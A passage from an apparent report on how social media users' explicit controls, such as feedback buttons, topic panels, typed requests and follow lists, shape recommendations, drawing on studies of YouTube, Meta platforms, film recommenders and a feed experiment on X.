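The problem arises only when a user's button presses affect other people. If she mutes an author in her own feed, it does not matter whether her motives are fair, because the feed is hers. A platform can therefore fully apply a control for the person who used it and be more cautious about applying it to everyone else.

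### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

Researchers have tested whether YouTube's user controls affect its recommendations, and their results differ widely. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), the larger test, covered 22,722 volunteers and about 568 million recommended videos.

The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos on YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. In four groups, clicking the button secretly triggered one of YouTube's controls. In the fifth, a click sent YouTube nothing, which gave the researchers a baseline.

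Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the same person had already rejected. Researchers judged resemblance by reviewing 40,000 pairs of videos, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, and Mozilla also used a machine-learning model for this. The most effective of the four controls prevented 43% of bad recommendations, and the least effective prevented 11%.

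In August 2022, Liu and colleagues simulated users with 140 automated accounts instead of using volunteers. Each account had one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the American political left or the political right. It watched 40 videos on its topic, up to half an hour of each. This raised the topic's share of the top ten recommendations on YouTube's home page, for example from 2% to 20% for the alt-right and from 11% to 37% for opposition to religion.

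Each account then used a single method 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. One group pressed "Not interested" on the first recommended video that came from a list of channels on the topic, then reloaded the page. On average, this cut the topic's share of the home page by 88%. In a comparison group that only reloaded the page, the share rose by 32%.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) |
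|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The studies' results are nearly the same for "Don't recommend channel". They differ most for "Not interested", which did best with the simulated users and worst with the real ones.

Behaviour after pressing the button probably explains much of the gap. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly and never went back to watching the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they liked. Liu and colleagues point out that some volunteers may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected, or used YouTube's own buttons as well. A system that learns from both presses and viewing would then have had mixed evidence. The volunteers probably also had years of viewing history, which a single press would do little to outweigh.

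The studies also defined unwanted videos differently. Mozilla looked for videos that resembled the rejected one, and many of these may have come from the same channel. Liu and colleagues counted videos on the topic from any channel. When their accounts used "Don't recommend channel", the blocked channels almost disappeared, and nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels. "Not interested" also reduced videos from similar channels that the accounts had not rejected. The difference in definitions could explain why blocking a channel did relatively well in Mozilla's test, but not why "Not interested" did so badly there.

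The 88% applies only to the home page, which Liu and colleagues checked straight after the last press. Their runs took less than six hours on average. They also found that none of the controls had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing. Mozilla followed people for longer and found that rejected content came back. One user removed a video from their history that described what eating cookie dough every week did to a grandmother's bones. Videos with nearly identical titles were still appearing three months later.

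Liu and colleagues had only five accounts for each method and topic, and ten recommendations per account, so a drop from 18% to zero means nine fewer videos out of fifty. Mozilla's volunteers had signed up to scrutinise YouTube and may have used it in unusual ways, although random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair. The data in both studies come from 2021 and 2022, and YouTube may have changed how its controls work since then.

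Mozilla's figures are probably the better guide for an ordinary user of that time, since they come from people using the site normally. Respondents to the survey by Liu and colleagues rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which agrees with the results of Mozilla's experiment but not with those from the simulated users. According to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube’s user controls are ineffective*, 39.3% of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that the controls made no difference.

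The simulated users also show that YouTube could recognise a topic and clear it from the home page, so technical limits alone don't explain its poor results with real people. The system probably treated a button press as one piece of evidence among many and gave viewing habits more weight. Under KGI's ranking, the press would outweigh viewing habits.

### Topic lists on Instagram and Facebook

Meta's newer controls cover topics as well as single posts. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" panel lists topics likely to interest a user, inferred from her activity in the app. She can remove topics or add others. She can also watch sample videos for each topic, as RTTNews reported in *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. The samples show her what a topic such as "fitness" covers before she removes it.

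Instagram began testing the panel in October 2025 for Reels, its short videos, and opened it to all American users that December. It extended the panel to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*.

Facebook followed in October 2026 with a version for its Feed and Reels that also accepts typed requests. Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) reports that Facebook may now also ask people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked about the post. If they answer, Facebook no longer has to guess whether the problem was the subject, the author or the tone.

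Meta said that recommendations adapt within the same session, in a statement quoted in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026). The company also changed the three-dot menu on every post to make the tools easier to reach.

Instagram has also been trying to make its panel more prominent. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in June that the company was working on making it "feel more present and useful". Ideas reported in Hutchinson's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026) include opening the panel by dragging down the home screen and placing a link to it between Reels. This suggests many people had not found the panel, although Meta does not appear to have published figures on how many use it or how much it changes their feeds.

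An outside test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could build up an interest in a topic on a set of accounts, as Liu and colleagues did, then remove the topic in the panel and count how often it still appeared. They would need to keep counting for some months, because content that disappears within a session may return later. Some accounts would also need to keep watching an occasional video on the removed topic, because real users do that and YouTube's buttons seem to have failed in that case.

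The panel's first list of topics is inferred from behaviour, so it contains whatever the user has lingered over. She expresses a preference if she removes "celebrity gossip" from it. But as with other defaults, Meta would be wrong to count the list as something she had approved if she never opens the panel.

A platform also decides which preferences users can express through its controls. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" panel does not let users request more posts from the accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Someone who wants to see more of her friends and less of strangers cannot get that by removing topics, and Meta would not learn that she wants it if it studied only what people do in the panel.

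### Rules on honouring explicit choices

Several proposals would stop platforms from treating controls as mere suggestions. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms give users easy ways to set which types of items they want recommended or blocked, and say that platforms "must honor those preferences". They wrote this guidance with American law in mind.

A regulator who adopted the rule would have to decide how closely a platform must follow a user's request. In Mozilla's test, even the most effective button let through 57% of the bad recommendations, which hardly counts as honouring a request to block something. But a user who rejects one cooking video may not want to lose all cooking videos, so a rule that required complete removal could also go against her wishes. A rule is easier to enforce for controls with a specific target, such as a muted word or a blocked channel, than for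 buttons that express general displeasure.

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to aim for long-term value by default when the user is a minor. A platform that does not know enough about a young user to do this would have to provide a feed without personalisation. This rule would give platforms a reason to make their controls easier to find, because they could lose the ability to personalise a young user's feed if they lacked explicit evidence of what that user values.

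The European Commission took a similar position in its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The guidelines advise platforms to prioritise what young users explicitly say they want over what their behaviour implies, and to let those users reset their recommendations. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them when judging whether a platform complies with the law.

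EPIC's Model Age-Appropriate Design Code would also cover adults. By default, a platform could shape a person's feed only with personal data that reflects their express preferences. Adults, but not minors, could opt in to a feed that uses more of their data to increase engagement.

The like-count figures suggest that this change of default would have a large effect, because many people would keep whichever feed they started with. If only a few percent of users set any control apart from following accounts, platforms would have to base most feeds almost entirely on follows, or not personalise them at all. How much they could personalise feeds would depend largely on whether a "like" counts as an express preference.

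Australia is consulting on a different approach, a draft Digital Duty of Care bill that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Few people use hidden settings, and when a setting is left untouched, it is unclear what the user wants. A prompt avoids both problems because everyone has to answer it, and those who decline have made an explicit choice.

Mosseri objected to the plan in September 2026. *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning that a chronological feed can cut engagement by as much as 50% and that satisfaction scores also fall sharply. He said that posts from companies, brands and publishers swamp such a feed. Constantin replies that the bill's supporters want lower engagement, and that brands post so much because Instagram's ranking rewarded them for it.

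That reply does not address the satisfaction scores, which are the more serious part of Mosseri's case. How much they support it depends on whom Instagram surveyed. If the scores came from people who had chosen a chronological feed, they would suggest that users regret the choice. If Instagram had assigned people to that feed at random, as it did in a 2020 experiment, the scores would be much weaker evidence about users who ask for it when prompted.

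## Requests in plain language and value questionnaires

When a user presses "not interested" on a cycling video, the platform has to guess why. Typing "more cycling, but no crashes" would make the reason clear. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make such requests practical because they can judge whether a post fits a request, however the user words it.

Facebook users type such requests into a chatbot prompt, according to Hutchinson. Qué!'s *Facebook activa 'Your algorithm'* (2026) reports that Instagram and Threads, Meta's text-based social network, had tried similar controls first.

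### From a sentence to a ranking score

A language model could in principle rate every item on a platform against a user's request. But a large platform may have billions of items, so each request would require billions of ratings. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), Carroll, Foote and colleagues avoid this by using large models only to prepare the system, which they built for films:

1. A language model looks at a real person's film ratings and writes requests that this person might make.
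2. Another language model rates how well randomly chosen films fit each request, on a scale from 1 to 5.
3. Two smaller models learn to imitate those ratings. One turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each film. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives the predicted fit.
4. When a real user types a request, the system converts it into numbers once and compares it with the lists it has already computed for every film.

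Carroll and colleagues estimate that, with ten million items and 1,000 people typing requests at once, their method would be at least 100 million times more efficient than direct rating. It needs little enough computation to be used in candidate generation, so a request can bring in items that the ordinary system would have dropped before ranking.

The predicted fit then becomes one more term in the value model:

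score = usual score + w × predicted fit

In the earlier example of two posts, the celebrity quarrel scored 0.45 higher than the leaking tap on predicted clicks and comments. Suppose the user has asked for "practical things I can do at home", and the predicted fit is 0.90 for the tap post and 0.05 for the quarrel. If we ignore the survey term, the tap post comes first when w is above 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53.

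In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues got better results when they ranked all the films by predicted engagement and by fit to the user's request, then combined the two ranks. For their user study, they gave fit a weight of 0.995. If engagement had the remaining 0.005, moving from last to first by engagement among some 87,000 films would count as much as moving up about 440 places by fit. Engagement would then mainly affect the order of films with similar ranks for fit.

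### Tests on film recommendations

The first experiment used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Carroll and colleagues picked random pairs of users and tried to make one person's recommendations resemble the other's, which served as the target list. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. A language model then compared the results with the target list and wrote a request to bring them closer, with up to three attempts. The best requests removed about 30% of the remaining distance for similar pairs of users and up to 45% for dissimilar ones. Real users have no target list to consult, so these figures show what a well-worded request can achieve rather than what people's requests would usually achieve.

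The second experiment involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using only filters and eight minutes using both filters and typed requests. The first four measures below are ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Able to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
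| Effort required | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "interested" were not statistically significant. Requests helped people most with expressing what they wanted. One participant said he knew the "vibe" he was after but could not put it into a genre.

The participants were all between 21 and 36, and Letterboxd tends to attract film enthusiasts. They had also come to search for films and received a $20 gift card for doing so. The study is therefore good evidence that requests work for people who make them, but it cannot show whether someone who opens an app to relax would type one. It measured interest in films, not whether people watched them and were glad they had.

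### Ranking by personal values

A user may care more about the values that posts express than about their topics. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people rank their feeds by 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The theory arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite ones, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

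Each user has a weight from −1 to 1 for every value. The weights can come from a standard questionnaire with 57 questions or from sliders that the user sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6. The system multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals.

Suppose a post describes a nurse who won a national award for opening a free clinic. Two invented users, Mira and Tom, have different weights:

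| Value | Rating of the post | Mira's weight | Mira's points | Tom's weight | Tom's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5 | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Equality | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| Reputation | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | | | 7.75 | | 1.5 |

A notice about a changed bus timetable expresses none of the values, so it would score 0 and rank below the nurse in both feeds, even if Tom takes that bus. The sum also favours posts that express many values. If someone gives five values a weight of 1, a post rated 2 on all five gets a total of 10, while a post rated 6 on just one gets 6.

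Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings on 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. The model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average. Each person's ratings also differed from the average of the others, by 1.07 points, so people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

The first study, in March 2025, tested whether 141 American users of X could recognise a feed ranked by a value that mattered to them. Each person compared two unlabelled lists of 20 posts from their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value from their questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked list 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They did much better with caring (89.7%) than with "respect", which meant avoiding upsetting or harming others (47.1%).

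In the second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. People could struggle to recognise their own feed even when the sliders had changed it a great deal. Among people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order of posts was almost uncorrelated with X's order (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1).

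People can also recognise a feed without preferring it, and they used the sliders in only one session. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say a longer study is needed to learn whether users would choose such a feed over the usual one.

General values only partly predict what people want in a feed. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the average correlation between questionnaire answers and slider settings was 0.39. A long questionnaire is deliberate, effortful and explicit, so it does well on three of KGI's four scales. But its questions are about life in general, so a platform that ranked posts by the answers would still have to guess how they apply to a feed.

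### Profiles that users can edit

A platform can show users a list of inferred interests to correct, so they don't have to start from an empty text box. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" panel does this, and *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Meta system behind it. A language model reads a summary of the user's recent activity and proposes interests. The system discards any interest with fewer than three supporting events in the user's history and displays some of the rest.

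When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without interest, and 29% reflected passing interests. Either kind of mistake would be hard to detect from viewing records alone.

If the user adds an interest, the system searches for matching videos, temporarily raises their scores and may reserve a few places for them near the top. Among people who then watched more than ten videos, an average of 79.6% of newly added interests were followed by a matching video later the same day. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway. In a randomised experiment, removing all these steps reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points.

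Removing an interest is less reliable. Meta's ordinary filter let some removed interests reappear, so the engineers tested an extra step that lowers the ranking of similar videos. This step reduced reappearances by 11.8% on the same day and by 24% after 28 days, compared with the filter alone. Guo and colleagues give only these relative figures, so it is unclear how often removed interests still come back.

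They also compared how users responded to videos that matched interests they had added and to other recommendations:

- Users liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others.
- For each negative press on a content control, users made 6.44 positive presses on matching videos and 2.95 on others.
- They spent 10% less time on each matching video.
- The share of videos they skipped within three seconds was 1.6 percentage points higher for matching videos.

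A platform would conclude that users had asked for the right things if it judged these videos by likes, and the wrong things if it judged them by viewing time. This may be because what people want on reflection differs from what holds their attention. But the matching videos may also have been worse in some ways. An AI model that played no part in the ranking checked a sample and found that 12.8% were not about the requested interest. The comparison was not randomised, so it cannot separate these explanations.

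### How Meta handles requests in words

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe another Meta system, which accepts typed or spoken requests. Users can also tap reasons that a language model writes to suit the particular post. The system combines a user's requests into a written profile of her likes and dislikes, merging duplicates, strengthening topics that recur, removing contradictions and adding related interests.

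A smaller language model then scores how well each candidate post fits the profile, with negative scores for posts that match a dislike. The system removes any post whose fit is below a set threshold and ranks the rest:

final score = α × fit + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The threshold makes this stricter than a typical "not interested" button, because a post that falls below it is excluded however high its predicted engagement. For the remaining posts, a request's influence depends on α, whose value Meta has not published.

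In a test on 1,029 examples labelled by people, the smaller model found about three-quarters of the posts that matched a user's stated likes. About a quarter of the posts it picked out did not match.

Meta's existing predictions contained little of this information. Near the top of their range, the predicted chances that a user would press "Show less" were about the same for posts that matched her stated wishes (0.208) as for posts that did not (0.199). A platform can therefore learn things from users' words that its models had not learned from their behaviour.

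Xu and colleagues also ran a live experiment for several months with adults in the United States and Canada. With the full system, people dismissed 1.70% fewer posts and disliked 2.74% fewer. Another group could tap the suggested reasons, but the system did not re-rank their feeds. This group used the feedback options more but did not dismiss or dislike significantly fewer posts, so the improvement came from using the answers to re-rank feeds. The experiment covered only tapped suggestions, so it does not show how well typed requests work.

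### Requests that are hard to follow

Early tests can make these systems look more capable than they are. Zhou and Joachims (2026) note in *SteerEval* that it is unclear whether current systems can follow the commands people might give by editing a written profile, such as to avoid a subject they find upsetting.

Vague requests can work well. A Letterboxd participant typed "Find older movies I would like" and thought the results were "pretty good". Another was vague on purpose because she did not want exactly what she asked for. The system can use a person's history to fill in what a vague request leaves open.

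The influence of a vague request depends on the formula. If the system adds fit scores directly, a request that suits most films about equally will barely change their order. If it combines positions, as Carroll and colleagues did, even tiny differences in fit move films up or down by whole places. A vague request then has as much influence as a precise one, even though the differences in fit may be mostly noise. Asking the user a follow-up question would avoid this.

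Requests can also conflict. A user might ask for fewer political posts and later for more about housing policy. Xu and colleagues' system removes contradictory entries, but they do not specify which request it keeps. Deleting either could be wrong, because the user may want housing policy as an exception to the first request.

A system can handle an exception more easily when the user states it in the same sentence as the request. The training data for CTRL-Rec included requests with explicit exceptions, such as horror films from the 1990s but without zombies. The method cannot yet handle a request for half comedies and half documentaries, because it scores each film separately and does not plan the list as a whole. Value sliders have a similar limit, since Mira cannot use them to ask for caring posts only when the subject is politics.

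Requests can also go out of date, as when a user asks for flat-hunting tips and then finds a flat. Guo and colleagues let inferred interests expire when her behaviour no longer supports them, but keep her explicit requests until she changes them. This stops the system from overriding her decisions, but the system may keep looking for flat-hunting videos. Xu and colleagues keep requests for a limited period, which solves that problem but could let a lasting request, such as "no diet videos", lapse without her noticing.

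Meta's editable profile has a partial remedy. After an initial period, the system makes special searches for an added interest only if recent viewing passes a threshold. But the user from the earlier example, who wants Spanish lessons and keeps watching football, looks much like someone who has given up on Spanish. Only the second would want the platform to stop looking for lessons. Asking "do you still want this?" every few months would tell them apart.

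### Whether people will write

At the 2024 workshop on ranking signals, some participants thought an AI assistant could overcome the low uptake of controls, because users' needs are too varied for a fixed set of buttons. But Cunningham and colleagues also recorded the concern that if few people press a button, even fewer may write a full sentence.

The most direct usage data come from MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 1,775 active users an editable, AI-written summary of their tastes. A pop-up announced the summary, and a button on the home page led to it. Over eight weeks, 216 people (12%) edited their summary, 96 of them more than once. Editing peaked in the second week and then declined.

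An earlier survey of the site had a similar response rate. It asked 2,122 active users several questions about their profile page and invited them to describe their taste in a short paragraph. Only 266, about one in eight, completed it.

These rates are higher than the few percent of users who actively use ordinary feed controls, but a large platform would probably see lower rates. The trial was open only to people who had logged in more than 12 times and rated more than 20 films in 2024, and they made up less than a third of the site's visitors during the trial. Among them, those who edited their summaries had already been more active than the rest. Deleting a name also counted as an edit, and that takes less effort than writing a request. But the edits did not affect recommendations, so people had less reason to make them than they would on Instagram.

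The people who did edit their summaries supplied information that the ratings had missed. They deleted or completely rewrote more than half of the sentences about films they disliked, but left nearly two-thirds of those about long-term favourites almost unchanged. One user said his summary was wrong because he had rated films he watched with other people.

Meta's papers do not show how many people would write requests in plain language. Guo and colleagues do not report what share of Instagram users add an interest. They report only that added interests make up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of the people who have added one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a limited share of users volunteer feedback, and that those who rarely do will mostly get the ordinary ranking.

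Suggested reasons make feedback easier to give, because the language model writes them and the user only has to tap one. When Meta showed these suggestions alongside fixed options such as "spam", with equal prominence, the suggestions received 76% of the taps. But adding them increased clicks on the feedback options by only 3.3%. If 2% of users gave feedback before and their number grew in proportion, about 2.07% would give it now. The suggestions made each answer more informative but did little to bring in people who never answer.

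For those people, an editable profile still contains only inferences from behaviour. To remedy this, Xu and colleagues propose asking users what they want when their habits seem to be changing, and applying what the system has learned from people who give feedback to those who do not.

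## Lists of followed accounts

People who never press a feedback button or type a request have usually still told the platform something, because most of them follow somebody. KGI accepts the list of accounts a user follows as an indicator of long-term value when she has given no more explicit evidence. The case for using it rests on four claims:

- Following is deliberate. It takes a decision about an account, whereas a user can add to her viewing time just by pausing on a post.
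- It lasts. A click describes one moment, but a follow goes on affecting the feed for years.
- The user can take it back. If an account is still on her list, she has at least not chosen to remove it.
- Far more people follow accounts than use any other control.

In *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), the Pew Research Center found that the median American adult on Twitter followed 89 accounts but tweeted twice a month. Twitter therefore had dozens of explicit choices from many people who rarely tweeted.

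Platforms differ in how much they rely on users' choices of whom to follow. Some feeds show only posts from followed accounts. X also shows posts from other accounts but multiplies their scores by 0.75, so these posts need a raw score more than one-third higher to outrank a post from a followed account. For example, if a post from a followed account scores 0.12, a post from an unfollowed account needs a raw score above 0.16 to rank higher.

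### What a follow means

A follow doesn't record the user's reason for it. She may follow a cousin out of courtesy, a competitor for work, and a politician she dislikes to know what he is saying. A feed that showed her all three accounts would serve the last two purposes fairly well, but a system that inferred her tastes from the list would recommend more politicians like the one she dislikes.

Some features on Facebook and Instagram make sense only if many follows are half-hearted. Facebook lets a user unfollow a friend and stay friends, and Instagram lets her mute an account without unfollowing it. Neither app tells the other person. If she mutes her cousin but keeps following out of courtesy, a platform would be wrong to treat that follow as a wish to see the cousin's posts. Instagram also lets users mark up to 50 accounts as favourites, which is clearer evidence than a follow of what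 they want to see. But this setting is optional, so probably few people use it, as with other controls.

Another difficulty is that people follow authors but are often interested in subjects. Someone who follows a chef for his recipes also gets his views on elections. She can unfollow him, but she cannot use the list to ask for only the recipes.

Reposts widen the gap between the list of followed accounts and the feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) counted the accounts that appeared in Twitter users' feeds in February 2023. In the chronological feed, about 7,400 were accounts the user followed and about 4,800 were not. The latter appeared because followed accounts had retweeted them, and the data recorded the original author. Following someone therefore also means seeing the posts by other people that they choose to retweet. The figures count accounts, not posts, so they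 don't show how much of the feed came from accounts the user didn't follow.

### How lists go stale

A list of followed accounts stays accurate only if people remove accounts they no longer want. *Fragile Online Relationship* (Kwak, Chun and Moon, 2011), one of the few large studies of unfollowing, tracked 1.2 million Korean-speaking Twitter users for 51 days. About two-fifths of the active users unfollowed someone in that time. In interviews, people said they had unfollowed accounts that posted in bursts, wrote about dull topics or described trivial details of daily life.

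So unfollowing was not rare on Twitter at that time, but the feed worked differently then. According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter originally showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Posts from an unwanted account kept appearing until the user unfollowed it. A ranked feed places posts she is unlikely to respond to lower down, which gives her much less reason to unfollow. People probably unfollow less now, although recent measurements are hard to find.

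Simple arithmetic shows why the rate of pruning matters. Suppose that each month a user loses interest in a fraction s of the accounts she still wants, and removes a fraction u of those she no longer wants. If she keeps following new accounts at a steady rate, the unwanted share of her list eventually settles at:

unwanted share = s/(s + u)

If each month a user loses interest in 2% of the accounts she wants to follow and unfollows 10% of those she no longer wants, about 17% of her list will be unwanted in the long run. If she unfollows only 2% of the unwanted accounts each month, half of her list will be. The two lists could look equally good to an observer, because an unwanted follow looks the same as a wanted one.

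A platform could ignore follows that show no recent activity. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) does something similar in a simulation of a chronological feed, where a user counts as someone's follower only if she retweeted that person in the previous month. This removes follows she has lost interest in, but it also drops the friend whose posts she reads every day and never shares. The follow list becomes a record of engagement again, although it was supposed to improve on such records.

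Asking users which accounts they still want to follow avoids that problem. When Instagram tested a button for resetting recommendations in 2024, it also invited people to review the accounts they followed and unfollow any they no longer wanted (Fortune, 2024). An account that a user keeps after such a review is much better evidence of what they want than one they haven't thought about in years. However, only people who look for the reset see the invitation, and they were probably already unhappy with their feeds.

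### How platforms shape the list

A list of followed accounts is poor evidence against a platform's predictions if those predictions influenced which accounts the user followed. Platforms suggest accounts when people sign up, beside the feed and after each new follow. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (2016), Su, Sharma and Goel found that after Twitter introduced its "Who to Follow" suggestions in 2010, accounts of all sizes gained followers, but the most popular gained substantially more than average.

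Ranked feeds also influence the list, since people tend to follow accounts they have come across. On X this is partly by design, as the ranking weights from August 2026 count a predicted follow eight times as much as a predicted like. This favours posts likely to lead the user to follow another account.

A suggestion can lead someone to an account she is glad to have found. But a platform may treat her list of followed accounts as independent confirmation of its suggestions. If its algorithm shows her an account repeatedly and she eventually follows it, the follow is some evidence that she wants it, but she has chosen only among the accounts she was shown.

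### The experiment on X

The best evidence of this influence comes from Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, published in Nature in 2026. They recruited American adults through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, accepting only those who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second about seven weeks later.

At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic "For you" feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it, so some people kept their usual feed and others switched, in both directions. About 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time, and data from a browser extension that some participants installed gave a similar figure of 89%.

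After the second survey, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. A language model classified the accounts by political leaning and by type, such as news outlet, entertainer or political activist. The table shows what share of each group followed at least one account of a given kind.

| Usual feed | Assigned feed | Conservative accounts | Political activists |
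|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Among people used to the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithmic feed raised the share following a conservative account by 3.7 percentage points. The share following an activist account rose by 2.3 points, which fell just short of statistical significance until the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics. Conservative activists accounted for all of this second increase. The number of liberal accounts or news outlets people followed did not change significantly.

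Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who moved to the chronological feed kept following much the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

The new follows then changed users' chronological feeds. The extension recorded the first 100 posts in each of a user's two feeds, including the one she was not using. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 60%, among people who had been switched to the algorithm than among people who had never left the chronological feed. This difference did not exist before the experiment. If the switched users had turned the algorithm off, they would still have been following the accounts they added under its influence.

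Political opinions followed a similar pattern. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and views on current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Switching it off had no detectable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the follow list helps explain the difference, because people who leave the algorithmic feed still follow the accounts they found through it.

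The main result on follows warrants some caution. It rests on 556 people who had been using the chronological feed and shared their account names. The researchers tested ten measures of whom people followed and found significant effects on three, which overlap. Chance alone would produce about one false positive in twenty such tests, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It may also differ on other platforms or on X today.

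The contrast between switching on and switching off is weaker evidence than either result alone, because people had chosen their usual feeds. Users of the chronological feed were a little older, more often had a degree (63% against 56%) and more often used X for serious news. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

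The study also did not measure whether people were glad to follow the new accounts. Some may have found accounts they had long wanted, and others may have followed in a moment of anger. For inferring long-term preferences, these reasons matter less than how quickly the lists changed, which took only seven weeks of a different feed. A platform that uses the list to check its algorithm should therefore give less weight to accounts the user first found through the algorithm. It could easily do this, since it knows where on the platform the user was when she followed each account.

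### How much of a feed the list can cover

Most users follow someone, but on many services the accounts they follow now supply only a small part of what they watch. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in *FTC v. Meta*, in which the US Federal Trade Commission had accused the company of holding an illegal monopoly. He found that Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. The shares had been 22% and 11% two years earlier, according to Meta's figures at the trial.

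Meta had an interest in making these numbers look small, because its defence was that it competes with TikTok for viewers and not just with other networks of friends. The judge accepted the numbers, and the direction of change fits what anyone can see in the apps. People spend most of their time there watching videos, increasingly from accounts they have no connection with.

Followed accounts include more than friends. A Facebook user may belong to groups and follow pages run by newspapers or football clubs, and an Instagram user may follow singers she does not know. The ruling's figures for friends exclude time spent on posts from such groups and accounts, so the share of viewing that comes from followed accounts must be higher than 17% on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. The figures do not show how much higher.

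People often accept a friend request because they know the sender outside the app, and refusing one can cause offence. Users face no such pressure to follow a newspaper, so following one is probably better evidence of what they want to read. A platform that counted only friends would ignore the more informative part of a user's list.

On TikTok, following matters less than on older networks. The app opens on a "For You" feed that learns from what people watch, and a person can use it for years without following anyone. YouTube has subscriptions, but its home page also recommends videos from other channels. Online shops and film services mostly have no list of followed accounts. If every recommender system were required to fall back on such lists, these services would have little or nothing to use.

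Even a long list of followed accounts can be of little use for some kinds of content. A teenager who follows 150 classmates has given Instagram plenty of evidence about her social life but almost none about which cooking videos she would like. If few of those classmates make videos, a video feed limited to accounts she follows will soon run out.

### Limiting the source and changing the order

A "chronological feed" often differs from the usual one in two ways. It leaves out accounts the user does not follow, and it sorts the rest by time. The two changes can occur separately:

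| | Newest first | Ranked by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts only | Instagram's Following feed for teenagers | Facebook's main feed in 2020, approximately |
| All accounts | A live stream of every public post | The "For You" feeds on X and TikTok |

The experiment on X moved people between feeds in opposite corners of this table. Gauthier and colleagues confirmed that the algorithm both added posts from strangers and reordered posts from followed accounts, so the results can't be attributed to either change alone. Together, the changes cut news outlets' share of posts from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one and raised entertainment accounts' share from 42.4% to 51.6%. People who followed newspapers saw far less of them in the algorithmic feed.

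Experiments that Meta ran with academics during the 2020 US election come closer to testing the effect of order alone. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed sorted by time for three months. The analysis covered more than 20,000 people on each platform. In 2020, the main feeds on both still consisted largely of posts from friends, groups, pages and followed accounts, so the experiment mostly changed the order of posts from sources that users had already chosen.

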